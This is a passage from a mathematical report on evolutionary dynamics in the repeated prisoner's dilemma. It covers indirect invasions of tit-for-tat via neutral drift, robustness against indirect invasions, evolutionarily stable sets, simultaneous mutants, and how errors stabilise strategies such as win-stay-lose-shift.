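As δ approaches 1, the limit for takeover approaches 100%, but the limit for entry approaches only 1 − c/b, which is 67% here. Defectors can therefore enter any population with more than two thirds ALLC, however long the game. The report's opening example had 60% ALLC and δ = 0.5, which put it above both limits. At δ = 0.75, ALLD can still enter the same mixture but no longer takes over.

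### One path from each zone

Each of the following paths starts on the TFT–ALLC edge, with 1% ALLD replacing players of the other two strategies in proportion.

The population starts with 60% TFT and 40% ALLC. After the newcomers arrive, ALLD earns 1.63, less than the population average of 1.97, so its share halves about every two units of time and is below 0.2% by time 5. The population ends at 60.5% TFT and 39.5% ALLC.

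With 30% TFT and 70% ALLC, ALLD earns 2.30 at first, well above the average of 1.98. The rounded percentages then run as follows:

| Time | TFT | ALLC | ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 69 | 1 |
| 5 | 30 | 65 | 5 |
| 10 | 34 | 51 | 15 |
| 13 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| 20 | 65 | 31 | 4 |
| 30 | 69 | 31 | 0 |

In the first 13 units of time, ALLD multiplies twentyfold, almost entirely at the expense of ALLC. Sigmund calls this a Pyrrhic victory. ALLD players get most of their payoff from ALLC partners, so their payoff falls as ALLC declines. By time 13 it is about 1.5, roughly the population average. TFT has been growing throughout, and defectors now meet so many TFT players that their payoff drops below the average and they vanish.

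With 10% TFT and 90% ALLC, the defectors again deplete the ALLC players they exploit, but faster. ALLD reaches 32% by time 5 and 91% by time 10, when ALLC is down to 3%. TFT then outnumbers ALLC, but at 6% of the population, its players meet each other too rarely to benefit. By time 20, the population is 99% ALLD.

There is a way to find where a path ends without integrating. Sigmund gives a quantity that stays constant along every path, which in the present notation is

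y^((1 − δ)/δ) · x^(−1/δ) · [δ(b − c)x − (1 − δ)c]

At δ = 0.75 this means that y(6x − 1)³/x⁴ does not change. Along the TFT–ALLC edge, where y = 1 − x, its value rises from zero at x = 1/6 to a maximum at x = 4/9 and falls back to zero at x = 1. Each entry point between 1/6 and 4/9 therefore has exactly one partner between 4/9 and 1 with the same value, and the path leads from the entry point to its partner. At x = 0.3 the value is 0.7 × 0.8³/0.3⁴ ≈ 44.2, and the partner is x ≈ 0.68. (The path in the table ended at 69% because it began with a full 1% of defectors.) The same quantity can be used to check a numerical integration, since a noticeable drift means the time steps are too long.

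### Entry is not takeover

For a very small number of arriving defectors, the constant gives both the highest share ALLD will reach and the mixture it leaves behind:

| ALLC share when ALLD arrives | Peak share of ALLD | TFT share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.4% | 49% |
| 70% | 19% | 68% |
| 80% | 64% | 97% |

In the last row, the defectors grow to nearly two thirds of the population and still die out. That ALLD can enter means only that its share rises at first, not that it will rise far or stay up. A large peak also doesn't mean that ALLD came close to lasting success, since the mixture with the largest peak also ends with the most TFT.

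The 80% case depends on the smooth dynamics of an infinite population. In a population of 100, a start with four fewer TFT players would be below the takeover line. I would not rely on that rescue in a small population, but the rescue from 60% ALLC has a wide margin for chance fluctuations.

Even mathematical accounts sometimes confuse the two thresholds. The caption to Sigmund's drawing of this simplex puts the dividing line between the two outcomes at a TFT share of c/(δb), which is the condition for entry. His text derives the correct line, (1 − δ)c/(δ(b − c)). Malik (2020), in *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, works through the same case and puts the line at c/b. With the numbers used here, these values are 4/9, 1/6 and 1/3. When ALLD enters a population of 30% TFT and 70% ALLC, it peaks at about a fifth of the population and dies out. Sigmund's caption and Malik's line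 both imply that ALLD would win, because 30% is below both 4/9 and 1/3.

*No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* illustrates indirect invasion with a simplex of the same three strategies, also at δ = 3/4. The payoffs in its simulations are 3 for mutual cooperation, 0 for being exploited, 4 for exploiting and 1 for mutual defection. These are the donation game's payoffs at b = 3 and c = 1 with 1 added to each, so the boundaries are again 5/9 and 5/6. According to the paper, ALLC can drift to a considerable share, which lets ALLD invade and take over. This is right when ALLC makes up more than 5/6 of the population. When its share is between 5/9 and 5/6, ALLD can also invade, but the invasion ends up restoring TFT.

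The example shows, as the paper needs it to, that an indirect route from TFT to ALLD exists when no direct one does. But the route is longer than the phrase "opens the door" suggests. ALLC has to drift through the whole middle zone before a defector appears, because one that appears too early sends the population back.

### How rare defectors repair a TFT population

The repair follows from the first of the three payoff differences. The ratio of TFT to ALLC grows at the rate δcz while any ALLD is present and stays constant otherwise, so selection can remove ALLC from a TFT population only while there are defectors to exploit it.

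This happens even when ALLD has no chance of spreading. Starting from 40% ALLC, the failed attempt by 1% of defectors still raised TFT from 60% to 60.5%. The same share of defectors raises TFT from 50% to 51.4%, but from 90% to only 90.1%. The effect is largest where ALLC is common, which is also where it is most needed. In the middle zone, a single attempt brings the ALLC share back below 5/9, so a second group of defectors arriving soon afterwards would decline at once.

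Sigmund concludes from this, somewhat perversely, that cooperators are safe only if defectors try to invade often enough. Between attempts, the mixture of TFT and ALLC can drift by chance, and over a long interval it may drift past 5/6. Defectors would do best to wait. The danger to a TFT population is greatest after a long time without defection, when nothing has revealed how many players would fail to retaliate.

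It would be a mistake to expect this repair along every line of equilibria. A useful contrast is the Hawk–Dove–Retaliator game, a model of animals fighting over a resource, which Bomze uses as an example. Hawks always escalate. Doves only display, and retreat if the opponent escalates. Retaliators treat each opponent as the opponent treats them. With a resource worth 2 and an injury costing 4, the payoffs are:

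| Payoff to row | against Hawk | against Dove | against Retaliator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| **Dove** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Retaliator** | −1 | 1 | 1 |

Doves and Retaliators tie at every mixture of the two, as ALLC and TFT do, and Hawks can enter once Doves are more than two thirds of the population. The difference is that Doves out-earn Retaliators when Hawks are present, because a Dove walks away from a Hawk with 0, while a Retaliator stays to fight and averages −1. Each attempted invasion by Hawks therefore lowers the ratio of Retaliators to Doves. Once Hawks have entered, they persist, and the population goes to an even mixture of Hawks and Doves with no Retaliators.

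The two games differ in that a player who retaliates against the intruder does better than one who submits when the intruder is ALLD, but worse when it is a Hawk. Before counting on rare intruders to restore a resident, one should therefore compare what the resident and its neutral mutant each earn against the intruder.

### Common errors in reading the picture

An integration that starts at 30% TFT, 69% ALLC and 1% ALLD comes to rest at 69% TFT and 31% ALLC. A slightly different start leads to slightly different final shares. This resting point is not a stable balance between the two cooperative strategies, because a population pushed along the edge between TFT and ALLC stays where the push leaves it instead of returning.

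Each mixture on the safe stretch of the edge, above 4/9 TFT, is neutrally stable, but the stretch as a whole does not attract every nearby state. It continues without a gap into mixtures with less TFT, which are also equilibria, so it cannot quite be treated as one stable object either. Bomze lists several phase portraits in which the neutrally stable points on an edge do not form an attracting set. One can test for this by moving a few per cent of the population from TFT to ALLC, restarting the integration, and checking whether the population returns to its earlier mixture.

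Stopping early is just as misleading. If the run from 70% ALLC ended at time 10, it would show ALLD rising continuously from 1% to 15%. A run from 80% ALLC would point to the wrong winner even if it stopped only once defectors were the majority. A low share of ALLD is not a safe stopping point either, because the share may still be rising. When ALLD is rare, the sign of 1 − 2.25x shows whether its share is rising or falling.

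Simulations with mutation can also end too early, while cooperation still looks secure. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* describes simulations that David Fogel published in 1993, in which cooperation emerged from a population of defectors. Most ran for 200 generations and a few for 1,000, too short to show whether cooperation would later collapse. Kristian Lindgren's 1991 simulations, which did show repeated cycles, ran for up to 90,000 generations.

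Finally, a run from one starting mixture shows the outcome in only one basin. Equal shares of the three strategies are a popular choice, and from there the population ends with about 80% TFT and no ALLD. That result is correct, but it doesn't show that ALLD wins from 31% of the triangle.

A grid of starting points is better, provided that it is fine enough. Baek and colleagues studied the same three strategies in an endless game with occasional mistakes, and tried every starting mixture in which each share was a multiple of one tenth and none was zero. With b = 1 and a 1% chance of error, all the starts led to the same long-run averages until c reached about 0.8. Above that, some of them ended at ALLD. The ALLD corner was stable at lower costs too, but the grid missed its basin, which lay between the edge of the triangle and the first row of starting points. At c = 0.8 and without mutation,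 their formula gives an unstable equilibrium between TFT and ALLD at about 8% TFT, while every point on the grid had at least 10%. Calculating the edge equilibria first would have shown that the grid needed points closer to the edge.

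## Testing a strategy for chains of neutral mutants

ALLC is an obvious neutral mutant to test against TFT, but a repeated game has infinitely many strategies, and the one that destabilizes a given resident may be an odd rule that nobody has named. In *Evolution of Strategies in Repeated Games with Discounting* (2007), van Veelen introduced the term "indirect invasion" for invasions that a neutral mutant makes possible, and noted that neutral stability does not rule them out. His *Robustness against indirect invasions* (2012) turned the idea into a test for games in general.

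### The definition

The test uses the same four payoffs as the definitions of an ESS and an NSS. For a resident R and a mutant M:

- M is a **neutral mutant** of R if π(M, R) = π(R, R) and π(M, M) = π(R, M).
- M **has an advantage** over R if π(M, R) > π(R, R), or if π(M, R) = π(R, R) and π(M, M) > π(R, M).

R is an NSS if no mutant has an advantage over it. An **indirect invasion** of R is a chain of two or more mutants. The first is neutral towards R, the last has an advantage over the mutant before it, and any in between are neutral towards the mutant before them. R is **robust against indirect invasions (RAII)** if it is an NSS and has no indirect invasion. This condition is stronger than that for an NSS but weaker than that for an ESS, because it allows neutral mutants that do not start an indirect invasion.

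Each link in the chain compares a mutant only with its immediate predecessor, as if the predecessor had already replaced everyone. This is enough to find the route, even though ALLD can enter a TFT population long before ALLC reaches 100%, because payoffs change linearly along an edge of the simplex. At δ = 0.75, ALLD's lead over the cooperators rises from −1.25 at the TFT corner to +1 at the ALLC corner, so if ALLD is ahead anywhere on that edge, it is also ahead at the ALLC end. How far ALLC must drift before ALLD can invade has to be calculated separately.

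### The search

With a finite list of strategies, the test is a search through a network:

1. Check that no strategy on the list has an advantage over R. If one does, R fails at once.
2. List the neutral mutants of R.
3. For each of them, look for a strategy that has an advantage over it. If there is one, the search has found an indirect invasion.
4. Otherwise add that mutant's own neutral mutants to the list, leaving out any already examined, and go back to step 3.
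5. If the list runs out, the search has found no chain.

Take the six simple strategies, with b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.75. TFT and its neutral mutants ALLC, TF2T and WSLS all earn 2 from one another, so a defecting strategy has an advantage wherever it earns more than 2:

| Payoff to row | against TFT | against WSLS | against TF2T | against ALLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ALLD** | 0.75 | 1.71 | 1.31 | 3 |
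| **STFT** | 1.29 | 0.97 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

The search finds three pairs in which a mutant has an advantage. ALLD and STFT both have one over ALLC, and STFT also has one over TF2T. Against TF2T, STFT defects once, TF2T does not retaliate, and both cooperate for the rest of the game. Neither ALLD nor STFT has an advantage over WSLS, but WSLS still fails the test because ALLC is also its neutral mutant. Neutrality is mutual, so strategies connected by neutral links either all pass or all fail.

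Whether TFT passes the test depends on which strategies are on the list. If the list contains only TFT, TF2T and ALLD, TFT passes, because ALLD earns less than 2 against both TFT and TF2T. If STFT is added, TFT fails.

### A game that passes, and the set behind it

Van Veelen and Garcia (2012), in *In and out of Equilibrium II*, give a small game in which two strategies are neutral and harmless:

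| Payoff to row | against A | against B | against Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| **B** | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| **Z** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A and B earn the same in every population, so their shares can drift. This drift changes the average payoff, which is 1 in a population of A and 2 in a population of B. But Z earns nothing against any strategy and cannot exploit either A or B. A and B are therefore both RAII, but neither is an ESS.

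Narang and Shaiju, in *Robustness Against Indirect Invasions in Asymmetric Games*, describe a family of games that pass this test. In these games, a player's payoff is the sum of two parts, one that depends only on the player's own action and one that depends only on the others' actions. Actions that tie for the highest value of the first part stay tied whatever the others do, so drift among them can't help any other action invade. A single round of the donation game has this form, with defection as the only best action. Repeating the game removes the separation, because a player's move can then affect what the partner does next.

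In the game with A, B and Z, no single mixture of A and B is stable in the sense that the population returns to it. The whole edge between them is. The matching concept is the **evolutionarily stable set**, or ES set, which Thomas proposed in 1985. As Schlag (1994) states it in *Evolution in Partnership Games, an Equivalence Result*, a set G of mixtures is an ES set if it is closed and not empty, every p in G is a Nash equilibrium, and every p in G has a neighbourhood in which

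π(p, x) ≥ π(x, x) for every best reply x to p, with equality only if x is also in G.

An ESS is an ES set with one member. In *On the Interpretation of Evolutionary Stable Sets*, Balkenborg and Schlag describe an ES set by what happens after a small mutation in a population that plays one of its strategies. No mutant can spread, and selection drives out any mutant from outside the set. The threshold for a "small" mutation can be the same for every member of the set and every mutant.

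*Robustness against indirect invasions* shows that a strategy is RAII exactly when it belongs to a minimal ES set, meaning one that contains no smaller ES set. This minimal set consists of the strategy, its neutral mutants, their neutral mutants and so on.

Narang and Shaiju prove a version of this result for games with several player roles. If R is RAII, the strategies that chains of neutral mutants can reach from it form an ES set. No mutant has an advantage over any of these strategies, because that would allow an indirect invasion of R. A mutant that ties with one of them in both comparisons is in the set by construction, and every other mutant does worse, as the definition of an ES set requires. Conversely, if R belongs to an ES set, so do its neutral mutants. If the straight line from R to a neutral mutant left the set, there would be a last point inside it, with mixtures just outside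 that tie with that point. The definition rules this out. The same argument applies to each later mutant in a chain. Since no mutant can have an advantage over a member of an ES set, R is RAII.

ES sets are useful in practice because, as Thomas proved, every ES set is asymptotically stable under the replicator equation. A population that starts near the set stays near it and converges to one of its members. In the game with only TFT, TF2T and ALLD, the set is the edge between TFT and TF2T. Selection removes ALLD from any population in which it makes up less than 11/18 (about 61%), whatever the split between TFT and TF2T.

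An NSS guarantees only Lyapunov stability, meaning that a population that starts close enough stays close. Bomze and Weibull (1995), in *Does Neutral Stability Imply Lyapunov Stability?*, note that this guarantee holds when players meet in pairs, but they give an example from a more general setting in which even an ESS is not Lyapunov stable. The guarantee may therefore fail in games with other kinds of interaction.

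The size of the disturbance a population can tolerate can also shrink as the population drifts. On the edge between TFT and ALLC at δ = 0.75, a population with 20% ALLC can absorb a fairly large disturbance. At 55%, replacing fewer than one in a hundred players with ALLC lets ALLD invade. The tolerance falls to zero when the share of ALLC reaches 5/9, whereas in an ES set the same tolerance applies at every point.

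A strategy that fails the RAII test may still belong to an asymptotically stable set, because the converse of Thomas's theorem is false. Failing the test shows that a route for indirect invasion exists, but not how long a population will take to find it.

Other definitions of a stable set are easier to satisfy, and some fail to rule out invasions that matter here. Swinkels proposed one in 1992 that considers a mutant only if it is a best reply to the population after it enters. Schlag gives an example with three strategies, T, M and B. T earns 1 against everyone. Against T, M and B respectively, M earns 1, 2 and 0, and B earns 1, 3 and 0. T passes Swinkels's test because B would do better than M in any population into which M has spread. Yet in a population of 90% T and 10% M, M earns 1.1 and T earns 1, so M spreads under the replicator equation even though B would earn more.

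### Why no strategy passes in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

García and van Veelen proved in 2016 that, if the continuation probability is high enough, an indirect invasion leads out of every equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so no strategy is robust against indirect invasions (RAII).

The theorem requires a rich set of strategies. García and van Veelen allow every deterministic rule that chooses a move from the full history of play. The smaller set of all finite automata also works. A finite automaton has a finite number of internal states, each of which prescribes a move and specifies the next state for each possible move by the partner. Automata can approximate any deterministic strategy as closely as one likes. The theorem also assumes that players are matched at random and never make mistakes, and that complexity itself does not reduce a strategy's payoff.

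Let S be any pure strategy in the donation game. The argument starts with what happens when two S players meet.

If two S players ever cooperate with each other, a mutant can make the same sequence of moves but ignore its partner. The mutant differs from S only in how it reacts to deviations from that sequence, and neither strategy deviates when playing S or the mutant. The mutant therefore earns the same as S against both and is neutral. Against the mutant, ALLD collects every benefit that an S player would have received and never pays c. This gives ALLD an advantage over the mutant, which completes the chain from S to ALLD.

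**If they never cooperate**, a mutant that defects until its partner cooperates and then cooperates forever is also neutral, because neither it nor S cooperates first. Against this mutant, a newcomer that cooperates once and defects afterwards loses c in the first round and gains b in every later one. Its average payoff is −(1 − δ)c + δb, which is positive if δ > c/(b + c).

With b = 3 and c = 1, no pure strategy is therefore RAII once δ exceeds 1/4. This threshold matters only for strategies that always defect among themselves. When δ is below 1/4, no player can profit from cooperating first, even with the most generous possible partner, and ALLD is RAII.

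The first half of the argument, applied to TFT, produces ALLC. Van Veelen and Garcia describe the same method for automata, which redirects the transition after a defection to the state that cooperation would have led to. TFT has two states, and redirecting one transition is enough to keep it in the cooperative one. The resulting strategy no longer punishes defection, but it behaves just as TFT does until a defector arrives.

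*Repeated games with partner choice* (Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues, 2025) extends the theorem beyond pure strategies to populations that contain any finite number of strategies, and to games in which players may leave a partner and find another. In those games, leaving is another form of punishment that a mutant can lose without lowering its payoff.

It also opens a new way out of defection. A strategy that defects once and then leaves is a neutral mutant of ALLD. Suppose it takes over. A newcomer can then defect in the first round and cooperate afterwards with any partner who has stayed. Residents never stay, so the newcomer cooperates only with other newcomers, whereas ALLD players would have stayed and exploited it. The newcomer earns 0 against residents, as they do against each other, and more against other newcomers. This route requires no minimum δ.

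All these results concern whether a path exists, but a path could be so rare among the possible mutations that a population would almost never take it. Van Veelen and Garcia (2010) raise this objection in *In and Out of Equilibrium* and report simulations in which populations do take such paths under a reasonable mutation process.

### A way out of defection

STFT is a simpler neutral mutant of ALLD than the endlessly generous one in the proof. It never cooperates with ALLD or another STFT player, but it returns cooperation if someone else begins. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* combines STFT with CTFT, which cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies its partner's last move.

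Against ALLD, CTFT loses c in two rounds and then defects. Against STFT, it loses c once. STFT answers with cooperation in the second round, when CTFT is still cooperating unconditionally, and the two cooperate from then on. With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.75, the payoffs are:

| Payoff to row | against ALLD | against STFT | against CTFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ALLD** | 0 | 0 | 1.31 |
| **STFT** | 0 | 0 | 2.25 |
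| **CTFT** | −0.44 | 1.25 | 2 |

Everyone in a mixture of ALLD and STFT earns 0. If STFT has share s, a rare CTFT player earns 1.25s − 0.4375(1 − s), which is positive when s exceeds 0.4375/1.6875 = 7/27, or about 26%. In general the threshold is

s > (1 − δ²)c / (δ(b − δc))

It falls quickly as the game gets longer, while the share of ALLC that lets ALLD into a TFT population rises:

| δ | STFT needed for CTFT to enter | ALLC needed for ALLD to enter |
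|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 33% |
| 0.75 | 26% | 56% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 63% |

Along these two routes, cooperation is easier to unsettle in short games and defection in long ones. This comparison does not account for how often the neutral mutants arise. Redirecting one transition in TFT's automaton produces ALLC, while getting STFT from the simplest automaton for ALLD requires adding a second state.

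Starting from 60% ALLD and 40% STFT, with 1% CTFT replacing players of both in proportion, the replicator equation gives these rounded percentages:

| Time | ALLD | STFT | CTFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 40 | 1 |
| 5 | 56 | 41 | 3 |
| 10 | 41 | 43 | 15 |
| 15 | 6 | 34 | 60 |
| 20 | 0 | 22 | 78 |
| 30 | 0 | 17 | 83 |

CTFT does not take over completely. STFT earns 2.25 from a CTFT partner, more than the 2 that CTFT players earn from each other, because its first defection goes unpunished. CTFT earns 1.25 in a population of STFT, whose members earn 0 from each other. The two strategies coexist at 1/6 STFT and 5/6 CTFT. In this mix, both earn 1.875, ALLD would earn only 1.09, and players cooperate in about 94% of their moves.

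Every successful entry leads to this mixture, so there is no middle zone like the one on the edge between TFT and ALLC. This is because STFT earns 0.94 more than ALLD from each CTFT partner, so the ratio of STFT to ALLD rises as long as any CTFT is present, and the population cannot fall back below the threshold.

For the same reason, a failed invasion by CTFT makes the next one easier. If 1% CTFT arrives when STFT is at 20%, it dies out but leaves STFT at about 22%. If another 1% then arrives, it shrinks to about 0.25% of the population, but by then STFT has passed the threshold, and CTFT slowly recovers and spreads. Rare cooperators therefore make a population of defectors easier to invade by favouring STFT, whereas rare defectors help preserve a TFT population by removing ALLC. In a population of 1,000, 0.25% is only two or three players, so chance would probably determine whether the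 second invasion succeeds.

The invasion doesn't require the extra round of cooperation. TFT earns −0.25 from ALLD and 0.71 from STFT, which are CTFT's payoffs divided by 1.75, so TFT can enter at the same threshold. It grows more slowly at first but then takes over the whole population, because TFT players earn 2 from each other and STFT earns only 1.29 from TFT.

The population stays at the mixture of STFT and CTFT only as long as no other strategy appears. CTFT ignores its partner's first move. A mutant that defects once and then always cooperates earns 2.25 against CTFT and 0.94 against STFT. Its average payoff in the mixture is 2.03, so it invades directly. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* gives reason to expect such invasions. After an indirect invasion, a population may go through a few more replacements before it reaches another Nash equilibrium, which another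 indirect invasion can then upset.

### Two mutants at the same time

In a chain, a neutral mutant has time to build up before the last mutant arrives. Two mutants can also be rare together and help each other from the start, even though selection would remove either one alone:

| Payoff to row | against R | against A | against B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **A** | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| **B** | 0 | 2 | −1 |

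R takes over any population that contains only R and A, or only R and B. But if A and B each make up 1% of the population, each earns −0.01 + 0.02 = 0.01 while R earns 0, so both spread. R dies out whenever all three strategies are present at the start, even if A greatly outnumbers B, because the rarer of A and B earns more and catches up. The population ends with equal shares of A and B, each earning 0.5.

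The invasion requires A and B to be present at the same time, but it doesn't require neutral drift. This overlap is less of a coincidence than it sounds, because a small group of A players disappears slowly. A does as well as R against R players and does worse than R only against other A players. If A starts at 1% of the population, its share takes about 100 units of time to halve, which gives B a long time to appear.

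The search described earlier also fails in this game if it covers only pure strategies. Neither A nor B is a neutral mutant of R or has an advantage over it, so the search would wrongly classify R as safe. The formal definition of RAII avoids this mistake by counting mixtures as mutants. An even mixture of A and B earns 0.5 against itself, while R earns 0 against the mixture, so R is not even an NSS.

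A complete search therefore has to examine combinations of strategies that earn the same as the resident against the resident, including strategies that selection would remove if each appeared alone. Let A and B be two such strategies and R the resident. Let a be how much more R earns than A against A, and b′ how much more R earns than B against B. Let h be A's lead over R against B plus B's lead over R against A. Some mixture of A and B has an advantage over R if h > 2√(ab′). Here a and b′ are 1 and h is 4, so the condition holds.

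Ghatak, Rao and Shaiju (2012), in *Evolutionary Stability Against Multiple Mutations*, define a stricter form of stability for simultaneous arrivals. The resident must earn strictly more than every mutant whenever the mutants are all sufficiently rare. They prove that a Nash equilibrium R meets this standard exactly when two conditions hold for every other best reply M to R:

- R earns more than M against M, and
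- R earns at least as much as M against every possible third strategy.

A resident that withstands every pair of mutants also withstands any larger number, and it must be a pure strategy.

An ESS can fail this standard for a fairly harmless reason. Ghatak and colleagues use a game with two actions in which players get −1 if they choose the same action and 0 if they choose different ones. The only ESS is to choose each action half the time. If one mutant chooses the first action a quarter of the time, another chooses it three quarters of the time, and the two are equally common, the population as a whole still chooses each action half the time. Everyone then earns −0.5, so selection neither removes the mutants nor favors them over the resident.

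TFT also fails this standard, because ALLC ties with it in both comparisons. But ALLC and ALLD cannot displace TFT while both are rare. If each makes up 1% of the population and δ = 0.75, ALLD earns about 0.77 and TFT about 1.98, so ALLD dies out and ALLC remains.

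## Checking whether errors and complexity costs change the verdict

An indirect invasion starts from an exact tie. ALLC can drift in a TFT population because the two strategies earn the same payoff until a defector arrives. André argues in *Evolutionary parsimony* that such ties are a theoretical oddity with little biological relevance, because two different strategies can't be strictly neutral towards each other. Real players make mistakes, and using a more complicated strategy may lower a player's payoff. Either effect would break the tie, so a tester who has found a chain of neutral mutants still has to check which strategy gains an advantage at each step, and by how much.

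### Computing payoffs when players slip

Suppose that in every round each player makes the opposite of the intended move with probability ε. Both players see the moves but not the intentions. Pal, Lambert and Nowak (2025), in *Stabilizing unconditional cooperation*, describe a strategy that remembers one round by its probability of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes. The player's own move comes first:

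| | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ALLC** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **ALLD** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **TFT** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **WSLS** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A match between two such strategies is a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one. Its states are the four outcomes of the last round. The payoffs follow in four steps:

1. Replace each 1 in the table by 1 − ε and each 0 by ε.
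2. For each state, read off the player's probability p of cooperating and the partner's probability q. For the partner, CD and DC change places. The next outcome is CC with probability pq, CD with p(1 − q), DC with (1 − p)q and DD with (1 − p)(1 − q). The sixteen probabilities form a matrix M, with one row for each current state.
3. Solve v = vM for the long-run shares of the four states. Errors make every state reachable from every other, so there is only one solution and the opening move doesn't affect it.
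4. The average payoff is v_CC(b − c) − v_CD·c + v_DC·b.

If the game ends with probability 1 − δ after each round, step 3 becomes v = (1 − δ)v₀(I − δM)⁻¹, where v₀ holds the probabilities of the first round's outcomes and I is the identity matrix.

Two TFT players in an endless game cooperate until one of them slips, and then take turns defecting. The next slip ends the alternation, leading to mutual cooperation or mutual defection with equal probability, and a slip during mutual defection starts the alternation again. Each of the four possible outcomes of a round occurs a quarter of the time, so with b = 3 and c = 1 TFT earns an average of (2 − 1 + 3 + 0)/4 = 1 per round against itself. Making errors rarer does not raise this payoff, because it lengthens the good and bad spells equally.

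Two WSLS players recover much faster. After a slip, both defect once and then cooperate again. The disruption lasts two rounds however rare errors are, so the average payoff approaches 2 as ε falls. Grim trigger does worst because, once someone slips, both players defect until they happen to slip in the same round. In Pal and colleagues' table, it earns nothing against itself.

Imhof and colleagues give the payoffs for our four strategies in an endless game. With b = 3 and c = 1, they approach these values as errors become rare:

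| Payoff to row | against TFT | against ALLC | against ALLD | against WSLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **TFT** | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **ALLC** | 2 | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| **ALLD** | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| **WSLS** | 1 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 2 |

ALLC earns 2 in a TFT population whose members earn only 1 from each other, so it now invades by selection instead of drift. ALLD can then invade ALLC directly, as before, so the indirect route from TFT to ALLD becomes two direct invasions.

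WSLS earns 2 against itself, and the other three strategies in the table earn at most 1.5 against it. By the earlier result on strict residents, WSLS resists all three together. Against a WSLS partner, WSLS out-earns each rival by at least 0.5. Against a mutant partner, a rival out-earns WSLS by at most 1 (ALLC, when the partner plays TFT). WSLS therefore recovers from any disturbance that leaves the others with a combined share of less than a third.

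The condition for resisting ALLD is b − c > b/2, which simplifies to b > 2c. Having the larger basin against ALLD requires the stricter condition b > 3c. At b = 3 and c = 1, the two basins are equal in size.

The ties in this table hold only in the limit of no errors. In that limit, TFT and ALLD both earn 0 against ALLD. With a small error rate ε, ALLD earns about 2ε against ALLD and TFT earns about ε, because TFT responds to an accidental cooperation by cooperating, and ALLD does not reciprocate. ALLD therefore still resists invasion by TFT when TFT is sufficiently rare.

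### Shorter games give the same direction but less force

At δ = 0.75, if players slip in 1% of their moves, most matches contain no slip at all. TFT earns 1.92 from itself and ALLC earns 1.96 from TFT. ALLC's advantage is only 0.033, against 1 in the endless game. For small ε it is approximately

εδ(δb − c)/(1 − δ)

This is positive whenever δ exceeds c/b, which is also the condition for TFT to resist ALLD. The conditions are the same because a TFT partner responds the same way to every defection, whether it is unprovoked or a retaliation. If the game is long enough to deter unprovoked defection, retaliating also lowers a player's payoff.

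ALLC does not replace TFT completely, because TFT earns slightly more when almost everyone plays ALLC. TFT saves c after a partner's slip, and ALLC players don't punish it. The two strategies coexist at about 18% TFT. As the error rate approaches zero, this share approaches 1/6, which is the threshold below which TFT shrinks in the error-free game when ALLD is present.

ALLD can invade well before the population gets there, once TFT falls below about 45%. A population that starts with 1% ALLC reaches that point in about 190 units of time. Under the replicator equation, ALLD then spreads, TFT recovers at its expense, and ALLC slowly starts to increase again. As long as TFT starts above 18%, the population cycles around a mixture of roughly 45% TFT, 53% ALLC and 1.5% ALLD. These cycles are not damped, and in a finite population chance could widen them until TFT falls below 18% and ALLD takes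 over.

### How mistakes can make a strategy stable

Errors undermine TFT, but they can protect other strategies. Boyd (1989) shows in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* that a pure strategy can be an ESS if mistakes are always possible. The strategy must be a "strong perfect equilibrium" against itself, meaning it is the best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves.

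The proof that no strategy is RAII relies on reactions that residents never use against each other, so a mutant can change them without changing its payoff. If players sometimes make mistakes, every finite sequence of moves occasionally occurs. A mutant that reacts differently to one of these sequences will eventually play differently from the resident, and it earns less if the resident's reaction was strictly the best one. In that case the mutant is not neutral, so it can't start an indirect invasion.

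For WSLS, there are only two situations to check. At b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.75, ignoring further slips:

- **After both players made the same move**, WSLS cooperates and earns 2 in every round. A player who defects once instead earns 3, then 0, and then 2 again. The gain is 1 now and the loss is 2 in the next round, which is worth 1.5.
- **After they made different moves**, WSLS defects and earns 0, then 2 from the next round on. A player who cooperates instead earns −1, then 0, and only then 2.

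Both departures lower the payoff, so WSLS is an ESS at this δ if errors are rare enough. The general condition is δ > c/(b − c), which is δ > 1/2 here. As δ approaches 1, it becomes b > 2c, the condition from the endless game.

ALLD passes for a simpler reason. A player cannot influence an ALLD partner's later moves, so deliberate cooperation always lowers the player's payoff by c and never brings a return. Boyd names ALLD and a modified version of TFT as having the required property. In one modification that works, usually called contrite tit for tat, a player who defects by mistake accepts one round of punishment without retaliating. The punisher earns 3 in that round instead of 2 and loses nothing later, so punishing gives a higher payoff than cooperating.

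Mistakes therefore make stable cooperation possible without ruling out stable defection. *Trembles may support cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma game* finds that mistakes make some conditionally cooperative strategies asymptotically stable, but only when the benefit is neither too low nor too high relative to the cost. The upper limit is less surprising given that the formula for ALLC's advantage over TFT also rises with b, since forgiveness is worth more when cooperation is more valuable.

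Stability also depends on the order of moves. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* confirms that WSLS is evolutionarily stable in simultaneous-move games if errors are rare and b/c is large enough. When players take turns, every stable cooperative strategy with one round of memory has to randomize after mutual defection, and none is an ESS.

### What separates Boyd from the claim that no strategy can win

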